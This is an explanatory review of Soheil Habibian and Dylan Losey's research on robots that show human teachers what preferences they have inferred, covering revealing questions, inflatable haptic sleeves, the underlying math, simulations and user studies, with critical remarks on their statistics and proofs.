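# Soheil Habibian's argument that learning robots should show their teachers what they have inferred

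## What Habibian argues, and how robots learn from human feedback

Soheil Habibian studies robots that learn tasks from people. He and his co-authors, chiefly Dylan Losey of Virginia Tech, argue that such a robot should keep its teacher informed, during teaching, of what it has and has not learned. Their work focuses on the flow of information from robot to person, while most work in the field tries to improve the flow in the other direction.

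The running example in *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) is a robot arm that puts away dishes. The teacher wants the arm to carry plates close to the table, so that a dropped one does not break, and then to stack them. The robot learns by showing the teacher two motions and asking which is better. From earlier answers, it has learned where the plates go, but not how high to carry them. To learn as much as possible about height from the next question, it should show two motions that are as far apart in height as they can be. One stays low and stacks the plates, while the other stays high the whole way and therefore never stacks them. The answer is very useful to the robot, but because the motions also differ in stacking, the teacher will reasonably conclude that the robot is confused about both.

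Habibian and his co-authors call this an informative question, because the robot chose it to learn from the answer. A revealing question is one the robot chooses to show the teacher what it has inferred. A question about the dishes chosen only for that purpose would show two motions that both stack the plates and both rise and fall along the way. The teacher could see that the robot is unsure only about the height, but both motions have the same average height, so the robot would learn nothing from the answer. The paper proposes a compromise in which both motions stack the plates, but one stays low throughout and the other starts high and comes down.

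### How a robot learns what a person wants

A trajectory is one complete motion of the robot through a task. Its features are the things the robot can measure about it, such as how high the plate travels or how far from the stack it ends up. At the start, the robot does not know the teacher's preference weights, which are numbers for how much each feature matters and in which direction. If the teacher wants plates kept low, the weight on height is negative. The reward function scores a trajectory by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Once the robot has estimated the weights, it looks for the highest-scoring trajectory and performs it, so a mistake in the weights leads to a mistake in behaviour. If the weight on height had the wrong sign, the arm would lift every plate as high as the task allowed.

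The robot keeps a probability distribution over the weights rather than a single guess, and the distribution narrows as evidence comes in. Saying that the robot "knows" where plates go means that this distribution is narrow. Where it is still wide, the robot has an unlearned preference. The distribution can also be narrow but centered on the wrong weights, which is a confidently wrong reward. This case is important to the argument because the robot has little uncertainty to report.

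The evidence can come from demonstrations. The teacher guides the robot's arm through the task, and the robot works out which weights would make that motion a good one, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But people often cannot demonstrate what they want, partly because they have to coordinate the arm's many joints at once. Their demonstrations can also reflect habits they don't want the robot to copy. Habibian and colleagues cite research in which people wanted autonomous cars to take fewer risks than they themselves took when demonstrating.

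When a robot learns from corrections, it moves first and the teacher pushes it when it goes wrong. A push towards the table is evidence that the teacher wants it lower. Nobody can correct every joint precisely, so several established methods assume only that the corrected motion is better than the original, not that it is exactly what the teacher wanted.

Comparisons take less physical effort from the teacher. The robot shows two or more trajectories, the teacher picks a favourite, and the robot shifts its belief towards weights under which the favourite scores higher. One choice between two motions carries little information, so it matters a great deal which motions the robot shows. In active preference-based learning, the setting of the dish example, the robot chooses them deliberately. Losey (2025), in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, treats all these kinds of teaching as comparisons,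 because someone who demonstrates one motion has chosen it over all the others they might have shown.

Whichever kind of teaching the person uses, the robot stores what it has learned as a distribution over several numbers or as the thousands of parameters of a neural network. The teacher cannot see this. They can run the robot and watch, but that shows only how it behaves in the situations someone thought to try.

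### Three claims about showing the teacher

Habibian's papers give several reasons why a teacher's false impression matters even if the robot still learns. The papers often present these reasons together, but they are best considered separately because an experiment that supports one may have no bearing on the others.

One claim is that people teach better when they can see what the robot has learned. Someone teaching a car to drive on the highway who sees that it is weak at merging can stop demonstrating lane changes and merge a few more times. Losey says that a robot learns faster if its teacher can tell which parts of the task it has grasped, because the teacher's effort then goes where the robot needs it. This can only work if the teacher has some say over what to teach. A person answering the robot's own two-way questions has very little compared with someone guiding an arm by hand,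 so the 2021 paper claims only that revealing questions need not slow the robot's learning, not that they speed it up.

A separate claim is that teachers who can see what a robot has inferred notice sooner what is missing or wrong. Testing this requires asking teachers what they think the robot has learned and comparing their answers with what it has actually learned. Teachers also need different signals for the two kinds of problem. A robot's report of its uncertainty will reveal a preference it hasn't learned, but if the robot is confident in a wrong reward, the teacher can catch the error only by seeing what the robot plans to do.

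Habibian also claims that teachers can better judge when a robot is ready to use if it shows them what it has inferred. Teachers can err by releasing the robot too early, or by answering its questions long after it has stopped needing the answers. The measure of readiness is regret, the reward lost when the robot acts on what it has learned instead of on what the teacher wants. A teacher who judges readiness well stops teaching soon after regret becomes small.

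### From questions to inflatable sleeves

Habibian worked on hardware before he turned to this subject. His master's thesis at Bucknell University, *Analysis and Control of Fiber-Reinforced Elastomeric Enclosures (FREEs)* (2019), modelled inflatable actuators for soft robots. He was a doctoral student in Losey's laboratory from 2020 to 2024 and then left for Apple, according to the laboratory's *People* page at Virginia Tech. In Virginia Tech's video *Robots collaborating with humans* (2023), he described the aim as robots able "to understand the human, and to be understood by the human", and named factory workers teaching an assembly task and people with physical disabilities as likely users.

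In the dish-stacking paper, which appeared in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in 2022, the robot informs the teacher only through its own motion. A parallel line of work added a separate signal. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues, 2021) describes a sleeve of plastic air pouches wrapped around a robot arm. Habibian joined the team for the extended version, *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2022). The sleeve inflates in parts of the task where the robot is unsure and deflates where it is confident, so a teacher guiding the arm by hand feels the difference. A screen would pull the teacher's eyes away from the arm, and a vibrating wristband would put the signal somewhere unrelated to the task. The extended version also has a display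 of three rings that inflate separately, which lets the robot indicate which aspect of the task it is unsure about.

Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues pose two questions for anyone teaching a robot arm by hand: has it learned enough to do the job alone and, if not, what is it still uncertain about? These are nearly the same as the claims about readiness and noticing gaps. Unlike in the dishes example, the robot imitates the teacher's actions directly, without first inferring a reward function, so the argument now covers learned behaviour in general. Another difference is that the sleeve conveys only uncertainty, so it stays flat whenever the robot is confident, even when the robot is wrong.

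Habibian's doctoral dissertation, *Communication-Driven Robot Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), brings the two lines of work together and adds a system that combines the touch signals with an augmented-reality headset. It also includes work on human-robot teams from *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (Habibian and Losey, 2022), in which robots divided up a job so that a bystander could see which part was theirs and find the split fair. The dissertation concludes that two-way communication helps robots "learn faster and adapt better" and gives people a more intuitive interaction based on trust. The 2021 paper made a weaker claim about its questions, so support for "faster" has to come mainly from the work in which people taught the arm physically.

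### The survey's case for closing the loop

Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues make the argument most fully in a 2023 literature survey, *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, which later appeared in *The International Journal of Robotics Research*. The survey starts with older robot arms, which recorded a person's motion and replayed it with slight modifications, so the teacher knew what to expect. A modern arm is supposed to watch someone insert a single chair leg and then fit the remaining legs itself, using motions nobody showed it. The more the robot extrapolates, the less its teacher can predict, which creates a gap between what the robot has learned and what the teacher thinks it has learned. In the worst case, according to the survey, the teacher discovers this only after deploying the robot and testing it extensively.

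Robots can narrow the gap in two broad ways. In implicit communication, the teacher infers what the robot has learned from how it behaves. If the robot shows one motion that carries a chair leg towards the table and another that carries it away, the teacher may guess that it has not learned where the leg goes. A teacher correcting a robot arm by hand can feel it push back and infer that it has not understood. Explicit communication adds a signal meant to inform the teacher. A robot might mark on a screen the moments when a wrong move would matter most, state its reasons in a sentence, or vibrate a wristband when it needs help.

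Implicit communication needs no separate signal, but it is ambiguous. When a robot fumbles a chair leg, it may be uncertain about that step or may have learned it incorrectly. The teacher should respond differently in each case, but can't tell from the fumble alone which it is. Habibian and colleagues also point out that most learning methods were designed without considering how the teacher would interpret the robot's behaviour, so anything the teacher learns from it is accidental. With explicit signals, the difficulty is deciding how much to include. A simple signal is quick to read but omits most of the learned model, while a more detailed one may overwhelm the person reading it.

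In the survey, Habibian and colleagues argue that reducing human input also reduces the teacher's chances to find out what the robot has learned. Researchers generally count it as progress when a robot needs fewer demonstrations, corrections or answers, but each of those exchanges also lets the teacher see what the robot is doing. For example, a person can watch the robot throughout and intervene on seeing a mistake, or the robot can keep several versions of its learned behaviour and ask for help when they disagree. The second method is far less tiring for the person, but it depends on the robot to recognise what it does not know, and the robot never asks for help if all the versions agree on the same mistake. The survey recommends that designers weigh the information lost against the effort saved, not that people go back to supervising everything. It offers the questions from the 2021 paper,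 which both gather and reveal information, as one way to do so.

The survey is more careful about trust than the dissertation's summary. Some researchers measure trust by how rarely a person intervenes, others by whether the person gives the robot a harder job, such as carrying a glass jar, and others by questionnaire. These measures need not rise and fall together. Habibian and colleagues therefore write that they "do not claim" communication always increases trust on any one definition, only that studies tend to find a rise in trust or something close to it. The survey also speaks of both increasing trust and aligning trust with what the robot can do. These goals conflict when a robot has learned badly, because a teacher who sees that the arm will drop the plates ought to trust it less.

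Losey reports that his group's game-theoretic analysis found that communication is not worthwhile when better teaching could barely improve the robot's performance, or when the person struggles to understand the signal.

### Robotics, and the nearest words to alignment

These robotics papers are about arms, plates and chair legs, and they use the terms transparency, interpretability and trust. They come closest to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, in the survey's discussion of active learning. Habibian and colleagues write there that a robot must choose its questions carefully to avoid learning, and then optimizing for, "the wrong reward". Alignment researchers have the same worry about a system that competently pursues a mistaken objective. The survey makes the remark in passing, citing other people's work, before discussing what teachers infer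 from questions.

The methods draw on some of the same research as the training of language models. The 2021 paper's citations on pairwise comparisons include *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues. AI developers later adapted that paper's approach to train chatbots on people's choices between answers. Habibian and his co-authors cite it as a technique for learning from comparisons and draw no conclusion from it about AI systems other than robots.

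## A mathematical model of what a robot's questions tell the teacher

For the dish-stacking paper, Habibian and colleagues developed a formula that estimates what a teacher will conclude from the robot's last few questions about its learning. The robot uses the formula to score every question it could ask, so that it can choose questions for their effect on the teacher.

### Summarising what the robot has learned

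The model starts from the reward function already described:

R(ξ, θ) = θ · f(ξ), with ‖θ‖ = 1

Here ξ is a trajectory, f(ξ) lists its features and θ lists the preference weights. Because θ always has length one, only the weights' signs and relative sizes matter. The robot's belief is its probability distribution over θ.

No teacher could take in a whole probability distribution, so the model compresses it into a short list of numbers called z*. The robot samples possible weights from its belief, finds the best trajectory for each sample, and records that trajectory's features. For each feature, z* contains the mean and the standard deviation, or spread. The means describe what the robot would do if deployed now, and the spreads show which parts of that behaviour are still uncertain. For the dishes robot, which has learned stacking but not height, Habibian and colleagues suggest a mean stacking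 distance of 0 with no spread, and a mean height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3.

Because z* summarises behaviour, it reflects uncertainty about a weight only if that uncertainty would change what the robot does. The compression also treats each feature separately, so it cannot represent a doubt such as "either low and fast, or high and slow".

### What the teacher infers

The teacher cannot see z*, but does see the questions. The model therefore gives the teacher a belief over the values that z* might take, based on the last k questions:

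b_H(z) ∝ P(z) × P(Q₁ | z) × … × P(Q_k | z)

P(z) is what the teacher assumed about z beforehand. P(Q | z) is how likely the teacher thinks it is that a robot with summary z would ask question Q. The model assumes that the teacher forgets everything before the last k questions, and it treats what the robot has learned as constant over those k questions. The robot actually learns from every answer, but this second simplification lets the model leave the answers out of the teacher's reasoning.

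The model summarises a question in the same way as it summarises the robot's learning. It takes the trajectories in the question, computes the mean μ_Q and spread σ_Q of each feature, and measures how far these are from z:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

The teacher expects the robot to show motions like those it would produce on its own, with differences in the aspects it is unsure about.

A purely revealing robot asks the question that maximizes b_H(z*), the teacher's belief in the truth. If the teacher has no prior expectations and remembers only one question, this is the question whose means and spreads are closest to z*. With a longer memory, the average over the last k questions has to match z*, so a robot that has just shown two high motions would do well to show two low ones next.

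### Three questions about the dishes

Suppose the robot with the z* above can ask one of three questions. The last column gives exp(−squared distance), which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Question | Stacking distances | Heights | Squared distance from z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| C | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

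In question A, the heights average 0.5 and each is 0.3 away from that average, so the match is exact. Question B is misleading because only one motion stacks the plates. Its stacking distances have a mean and a spread of 0.5, but both are zero in z*, and each mismatch adds 0.25. In question C, one motion starts low and ends high while the other does the reverse, so both have the same average height. The mean is right, but the spread is 0 instead of 0.3.

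Question C is very close to the purely revealing question that Habibian and colleagues describe, but it does not quite fit their formula. They expect the rise and fall within each motion to show the teacher the robot's doubt about height, but the formula measures only how much a feature differs between the two motions. For the robot to learn nothing from the answer, the height feature must be an average over each motion. Question C then has no spread in height and scores below question A.

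Question A, the revealing question that scores highest under the formula, looks much more like the paper's compromise question, so its answer would also teach the robot something about height. To see why, suppose the robot's belief is split evenly between weights whose best motion has a height of 0.2 and weights whose best motion has a height of 0.8. Those two motions have exactly the means and spreads in z*. By showing them side by side, the robot reveals its doubt and asks the teacher to resolve it.

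The scores also depend on the units. If height ran from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, the squared distance for question C would rise from 0.09 to 0.81, and question C would score below the misleading question B. A designer using the formula therefore has to decide how much a difference in height should count relative to a difference in stacking.

### Adding information gain

For the robot's side of the exchange, Habibian and colleagues use information gain, the standard of its time for active preference-based learning:

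I(θ*; q | Q) = H(θ* | Q) − E[H(θ* | q, Q)]

Here θ* is the teacher's true weights, q is the answer, E is an average over the possible answers and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the weights once the teacher answers. The method comes from *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), which Losey co-wrote. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines it with demonstrations, which give the robot a rough idea of the task before it starts asking questions.

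Bıyık and colleagues show that information gain also equals the robot's uncertainty about what the teacher will answer, minus the teacher's uncertainty when answering. A good question is therefore easy for the teacher to answer, but the robot can't predict the answer. Question C has zero information gain because its two options earn the same reward whatever the weights are. An earlier method, volume removal, could still choose such a question, because Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options is an optimal solution to its optimisation problem. In their illustration, someone has to choose between a robot reaching for a plate at 4.9 and at 5.1 metres per second.

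They also tried to make questions more interpretable by subtracting a penalty that is lowest when one feature differs much more than all the others. This penalty is lower for question A than for question B. But it does not depend on what the robot has already learned, and it would be lower still for a question in which only the stacking distance varied from 0 to 1. Such a question scores only 0.55 in the revealing model, because it suggests a doubt that the robot does not have.

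The combined method chooses the question that maximises a sum:

I(θ*; q | Q) + λ · b_H(z*)

When λ is 0, the robot chooses questions based only on what it will learn, and when λ is very large, based only on what the teacher will infer. The sum adds an amount of information to a probability, which have no common scale, so designers have to find a value of λ by trial.

Later in teaching, the two terms favor different questions. Suppose the spread in height has fallen from 0.3 to 0.05 while everything else in z* stays the same. The best revealing question now shows heights of 0.45 and 0.55. Two identical motions at 0.5 would score 0.998, compared with 0.94 for question A. In the choice model that Bıyık and colleagues use, the probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. A teacher who cared only about keeping the plates low would pick the lower motion about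 65% of the time in question A, but only about 52% of the time, close to chance, when the heights are 0.45 and 0.55. The robot should therefore keep its options far apart to learn the last details about height, even though bringing them together would better show the teacher how little doubt remains.

### Do questions become purely revealing?

Habibian and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that a robot maximising the sum of information gain and the revealing term converges towards purely revealing questions. They assume that the teacher's preferences never change and that the teacher always picks the option with the higher reward. They argue that information gain is then monotone and submodular, so it falls to zero and leaves only the revealing term.

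Monotone means that further answers never reduce the total information gained. Submodular means that returns diminish, so an observation adds at least as much information early on as it would later. Krause and Guestrin (2012) show in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* that information gain is not always submodular. In their counterexample, two coins are tossed and the quantity of interest is whether they match. Seeing the first coin gives no information about this and seeing the second gives the answer, so the second observation adds more than the first. They prove that information gain is submodular when the observations are independent of one another given the quantity of interest. That condition holds here because each answer depends only on the question and the teacher's weights.

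Diminishing returns alone don't imply that the gain from each question eventually falls to zero, because constant returns also satisfy the definition. The number-guessing game in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) is an example. If the number is one of 1,024 possibilities, each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the range and yields one bit, so the tenth question yields as much information as the first. The gain then stops only because one possibility is left.

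Preference weights are continuous, so the robot need not run out of informative questions. In *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) proved that, for linear preferences like these, a questioner who can construct any options can reduce uncertainty by a fixed amount with every question, whatever the earlier answers were. With two features, the weights lie somewhere on a circle, and each well-chosen comparison halves the arc where they could be, leaving a smaller arc to halve next. This could go on forever with a teacher who reliably picks the better option however small the difference, as Proposition 1 assumes.

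The proposition holds because the questions are limited. In the journal version, Habibian and colleagues specify that the robot chooses from a discrete set, which they make in advance by adding random noise to a trajectory and pairing up the results. The 2021 preprint mentioned only "feasible" questions. Perfectly consistent answers to a finite list of questions contain a finite amount of information, since repeating a question adds nothing. Realistic human error would have a similar effect. If people answer almost at random when two options are nearly equal, the robot can learn little from any question once it has narrowed down the weights.

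*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes the same decline in the value of new questions and ends the algorithm when asking is no longer worthwhile. Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule also ends the questioning once even the best question wouldn't provide enough information to justify asking it. The robot in Proposition 1 keeps asking, and its questions gradually become demonstrations of what it has learned.

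The robot may still have more to learn, because only the questions it asks have to become uninformative. If another question would still yield 0.05 bits, but its revealing score is lower by more than 0.05/λ, the robot will pass over it every time. A robot with a large λ can therefore settle into revealing questions while it still has a good deal to learn.

The proposition also leaves out the case where revealing questions may matter most, when the robot is confident in the wrong reward. Habibian and colleagues note that this can happen if the teacher answers several questions incorrectly or later wants something different. The robot then has no uncertainty to show, but z* also contains the means, so its questions still show the behaviour it has learned. A teacher who wants plates carried at a height of 0.2 would see both motions carry them at 0.8, which reveals the mistake in a way the inflatable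 sleeve cannot. But choosing between two identical wrong motions gives the robot no information, so the teacher needs some other way to correct it.

### The simulations

Habibian and colleagues compared four ways of choosing questions: at random, for information gain only, for revealing only, and for the sum of the two with λ = 1 and k = 3. In each of two environments, a robot arm and a car, 100 simulated teachers with randomly drawn preferences answered 20 questions. The arm's features were its height, its distance from a ball and whether it finished above a bowl. The car's features were its speed, its distance from obstacles and its distance from the centre of the lane.

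The simulated teachers usually preferred the option with the higher reward, but they made mistakes and could answer "I don't know". That answer was most likely when the options were equally good, but even then the formula gave it a probability of only 46%. Human error is the gap between z* and the simulated teacher's belief about it. The results for the arm after 20 questions were as follows.

| How the robot chose questions | Human error | Regret | "I don't know" |
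|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Information gain only | 0.73 | below 0.01 | 30% |
| Revealing only | 0.37 | 0.02 | 18% |
| Both (λ = 1) | 0.39 | below 0.01 | 33% |

The combined robot did about as well on human error as the robot that only revealed what it had inferred, and about as well on regret as the robot that only gathered information. Teachers whose robot only gathered information were no better informed than teachers whose robot asked random questions.

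Part of this result follows from how the simulation was set up. The simulated teacher interprets questions with the same formula that the robot optimises, so the robot ought to achieve a low human error. Experiments with people are needed to test whether they interpret questions this way. The regret figures are less circular, because regret depends on how the teachers answer and not on what they believe about the robot. The combined robot could have learned more slowly as a result of asking clearer questions, but it didn't. The dishes example suggests that this is because questions like A, which serve both purposes, are probably not rare.

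The evidence on difficulty is weaker. Habibian and colleagues write that the combined questions were slightly easier to answer than the information-gain ones. But after 20 questions with the arm, teachers who got the combined questions said "I don't know" slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. Any advantage must have come earlier in the session or in the driving environment.

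For the arm, raising λ from 1 to 10, which gave the revealing term more weight, reduced human error from 0.39 to 0.33 but increased regret from 0.001 to 0.008. At 100 and 1,000, regret was about 0.02, as bad as for the robot that only revealed, and human error was no lower than at 10. Even at 0.5, the lowest setting, the questions were more revealing than those of the information-gain robot. Small differences in these results are weak evidence, because two sets of runs with the same settings (λ = 1 and k = 3) gave human errors of 0.39 and 0.36.

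The teacher's memory also mattered. When the teacher remembered only the latest question, human error did not fall over the session. This is probably because, under the formula, a teacher with no prior expectations is left after one question with a standard deviation of about 0.7 on each number in z*, which is very wide for features that run from 0 to 1. Three questions reduce it to about 0.4. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with λ = 1 and a k of at least 3. Human error fell from 0.36 with a memory of three questions to 0.26 with a memory of ten, then rose to 0.30 with all twenty, although they describe the method as largely insensitive to k. The rise may come from old questions that reflect the robot's earlier, less accurate estimates, which the simulated teacher still treats as current.

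## Experiments in which people taught robots that showed their learning

Habibian and colleagues tried the robot's questions on people who knew nothing about the formula, to find out whether they would interpret the questions the way it assumes.

### Reading the robot's questions

Fifty people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Each person watched a robot arm ask six sets of three questions as it learned the same three preferences as in the simulations, about height, the ball and the bowl. In half of the sets the robot was unsure only about height, and in the other half it was unsure about both height and the ball. Nobody told the participants which sets were which. After each set they rated how well the robot understood each preference, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood).

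Participants mostly recognized which preferences the robot had learned. When the robot was unsure only about height, the average ratings were 4.67 for the ball, 4.15 for the bowl and about 2.7 for height. When it was unsure about both height and the ball, they were 2.22 for height, 2.17 for the ball and about 3.6 for the bowl. In both cases, the differences between known and unknown preferences were statistically significant (p < .001). But the ratings didn't fully match the robot's actual confidence. It was confident about the bowl throughout, yet participants rated the bowl more than half a point lower when the robot was also unsure about the ball.

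All of these questions were chosen only to reveal what the robot had learned. Habibian and colleagues reasoned that if people couldn't interpret these, they would be unlikely to interpret vaguer ones. The study is a fair test of the premise that people draw conclusions from a robot's questions, but it can't show that revealing questions are clearer than ordinary ones, because it didn't include any other kind. The participants also only watched the robot and had no preferences of their own to teach it.

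A second group of 50 people compared two kinds of revealing question, again with robots unsure about height and the ball. One robot varied both in every question, while the other varied one at a time. Habibian and colleagues found no significant difference (p = .66). They concluded that a single question can convey several things, though they expected this not to hold with more than three preferences.

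The statistical test behind that conclusion is a poor fit because it checks whether one kind of question led to higher ratings overall. Clearer questions should raise the rating for the bowl and lower the other two, and those changes would cancel out. The gap between the bowl's rating and the average for the two unknown preferences was 1.05 points when the robot varied everything at once and 1.38 points when it varied one thing at a time, so questions that vary one thing at a time may be somewhat clearer.

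In their work on robot teams, Habibian and Losey found that people could similarly tell which part of a job the robots were leaving to a person. Fifty online participants watched some teams that divided the work for speed and others that divided it to be easy to follow. They predicted the teams that were easier to follow more accurately, and in a game where agents move to targets, they chose those teams as future teammates 111 times out of 150. In a later study with two real robot arms, people preferred to keep working with teams that were easy to follow, and liked them even more if the work was also evenly split. These robots hadn't learned anything from the people watching, so the results are about making a plan clear and don't bear directly on learned rewards.

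### Answering the questions in person

In the first test with a physical robot, ten people taught a robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects onto shelves. Each person taught every task twice, without knowing which method the robot was using. It chose its questions for information gain alone in one round and used the combined method in the other. The robot asked eight questions each time, then played back the best motion it had learned. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

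| What people rated | Information gain only | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Questions were easy to answer | 4.12 | 5.40 |
| Questions revealed what the robot had learned | 3.12 | 5.22 |
| Questions focused on specific parts of the task | 3.72 | 4.97 |
| Learned behaviour matched what they wanted | 5.47 | 5.92 |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last is not (p = .233). The largest effect was on how much the questions revealed (F = 27.81, compared with 10.55 for focus; a table in the 2021 preprint swaps these two figures). Habibian and colleagues also measured how far the motions in each question were from the motion the robot finally learned. With the combined method, this distance shrank during teaching, as their proposition predicts. The other robot often kept showing motions far from what it had learned.

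This supports the modest claim that questions that reveal what a robot has learned need not slow its learning. Ten people are too few to show that the two robots learned equally well, but the combined robot's average was, if anything, slightly higher. The measure also relies on people's opinions, because there was no independent record of what each person wanted.

Some participants were unsure how to answer when one motion got the height right and the other got the stacking right. Habibian and colleagues had expected them to choose the motion that got the more important feature right. They now suspect that a question can vary several features when it is meant to show what the robot has learned, but should vary only one when the robot needs a clear answer.

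### Spotting a gap and knowing when to stop

A second group of ten people did two tests that bear more directly on the practical argument, because the researchers could check whether the participants' beliefs about the robot were correct.

In the first test, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and whether to place it at the front or back. Habibian and colleagues designed the task so that the robot never learned which cup, whatever answers people gave. After twelve questions, people rated how well it had learned each preference, from 1 to 7. After teaching the information-gain robot, they gave ratings near the middle of the scale for all three preferences, including 4.50 for the shelf and 4.15 for front or back, though the robot had learned both. With the combined robot, those two ratings rose to 6.05 and 6.60, and Habibian and colleagues report that people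 correctly recognised that it had not learned the cup.

The figures for the cup are unreliable. The appendix gives an average of 6.75 for the combined robot, which would mean that people were almost certain it *had* learned the cup. That row is identical to the row for how interpretable people found the robot, so it is probably a copying error. The paper's text is clear about the direction of the result but gives no usable number for how well people spotted the gap in the robot's learning.

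In the second test, people taught the robot to stack dishes and could stop and deploy it after any question, up to a limit of twelve. Habibian and colleagues counted the robot as ready once its regret fell below 0.2, which usually took two to four questions. People deployed the combined robot after about six questions. They answered all twelve of the information-gain robot's questions because they never felt confident enough to stop.

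This is the paper's best evidence for the claim about readiness, and the difference is large. It is less clear that revealing questions are needed to produce that difference. By the end, the combined robot's questions are in effect demonstrations of what it will do. The information-gain robot gave no such demonstrations, and a button marked "show me what you would do now" might have removed much of the difference. Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule might also have ended the questions early without the person having to judge anything. Habibian and colleagues tested neither alternative. They also don't explain how they calculated regret, which requires knowing what the person really wanted. One participant changed their mind several times, so nobody could say when that robot was ready.

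The test also mainly measures whether people kept teaching too long, since the robot soon learned the task and there was almost no other mistake to make. It doesn't measure whether people would have held back a robot that had learned badly, which is arguably more important for safety.

The p-values in both in-person studies make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the tests appear to treat each person's several ratings as if they came from different people. Comparing ten people's average ratings of two robots would give at most 18 degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent observations), but the published tests have 78 in the first study and 38 in the second. Rating gaps of around two points on a seven-point scale may well remain statistically significant in a stricter analysis.

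### Feeling the robot's uncertainty

The sleeve experiments concern the other claim, that people teach better when they know what the robot has learned. The first experiment predates Habibian's involvement. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues trained a robot arm on five expert demonstrations of each of three tidying tasks, but left out either the beginning or the end of each task so that the robot was unsure about that part. Ten people guided the arm through each whole task while it signalled its uncertainty, then gave a second demonstration of only the part they thought it needed.

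The signal came from the inflatable sleeve around the arm, a similar sleeve on the table, or a percentage on a screen. With the sleeve around the arm, people spent less time on the second demonstration, and retraining on that demonstration reduced the robot's uncertainty more than with either alternative. People also identified the right part of the task better than with the sleeve on the table, but not significantly better than with the screen (p = .287).

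So people may have learned where the gap was about as well from the screen as from the sleeve. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues think the difference came from the quality of the demonstrations. People using the screen kept pausing to look at it, and the robot then learned from motions with stops in them. Everyone taught with one of three displays that gave the same information, so the experiment can compare the displays but can't show how much the information itself helps.

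Reduced uncertainty is also a flawed measure of learning here. It meant only that the outputs of several trained models differed less, and a poor demonstration could lead all of them to the same mistake.

The later experiment with three signals, by Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, did include a demonstration without feedback. Twelve people guided a robot arm through a pretend welding job. At different points, the robot prompted them to attend to its distance from the table edge, its height or its angle. The prompts came through a screen, sleeves that each carried one signal at a different place on the arm, or sleeves that each carried all three. In an earlier bench test, people had identified signals slightly more accurately when each had its own sleeve (96% against 93%), but took longer. Separate sleeves were clearly worse during teaching, because people had to keep moving their hands to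 check each one. Demonstrations improved least with this design, and nobody chose it as their favourite; eight people chose the combined sleeves and four the screen. The combined sleeves and the screen improved demonstrations by similar amounts (p = .769), though people finished faster with the combined sleeves.

The improvement over no feedback is hard to interpret. The demonstration without feedback always came first, so people had practised before they got any signals. More importantly, the researchers had randomised which feature mattered at which point, so people could not know this without a prompt. The experiment shows that people can follow three tactile prompts while moving a heavy arm, but it is weak evidence that knowing a robot's state of learning makes someone a better teacher.

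### Assembling a chair

The chair experiment in the 2023 survey is a better test of that. Habibian and colleagues had twelve people teach a robot arm that had partly learned how to fit wooden legs into a chair. The participants could stop the arm at any time and move it to where it should have gone, and it retrained on each correction. Like the robot in the first sleeve experiment, it learned by imitation, without inferring a reward function.

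Every participant taught the robot in three conditions. In one, they had only the robot's behaviour to judge by. In another, a screen showed coloured balls at the points the robot planned to reach, green where it was confident and red where it was unsure. In the third, an augmented-reality headset showed markers in the workspace, and a wristband squeezed when the robot approached a point it was unsure about.

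When people saw only the robot's behaviour, they misread which leg it was reaching for 35% of the time. One person, for instance, saw the arm reaching for the leftmost leg and "corrected" it to the rightmost, which taught the robot about a different step from the one it was attempting. People never made this mistake with the screen or with the headset and wristband. The robot's errors in reaching and placing the legs were also smaller after teaching with either display, and smallest with the headset and wristband.

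This experiment is the strongest support for the claim about teaching, because it includes a robot with no added signal and measures the robot's accuracy rather than relying on a questionnaire. But people in the behaviour-only condition didn't even know where the arm was going next. Showing a robot's next target would probably help anyone working beside it, whether or not it was learning. The experiment doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of knowing what the robot had learned or where it was unsure.

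People also trusted the robot more with the screen than with behaviour alone. Trust rose with the headset and wristband too, but not significantly, and several people complained that the headset was heavy. Nobody checked whether trust matched the robot's actual competence. Habibian's dissertation abstract lists "co-adaptation", in which person and robot adjust to each other, among the measured benefits of its case study with this kind of system. The survey's results don't support that. How much people reported adapting did not differ significantly between conditions (p = .70), and their answers to the two questions about adapting weren't consistent enough to be a reliable measure.

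At most 54 people took part in the five in-person teaching experiments, mostly young adults from around one university. The tasks had two or three things for the robot to learn and took place on a table in a laboratory. Such experiments are normal in robotics research and fine for showing that an idea can work, but they give little guidance on a robot that has fifty preferences to convey or a person who has been teaching one for a month.

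### A gap is easier to catch than a confident mistake

The robot that never learned which cup to pick up still had some uncertainty to show. A robot could instead learn the wrong reward with high confidence, for example by inferring that its teacher wanted the red cup when they wanted the blue one. None of these experiments tests whether people would notice that kind of error.

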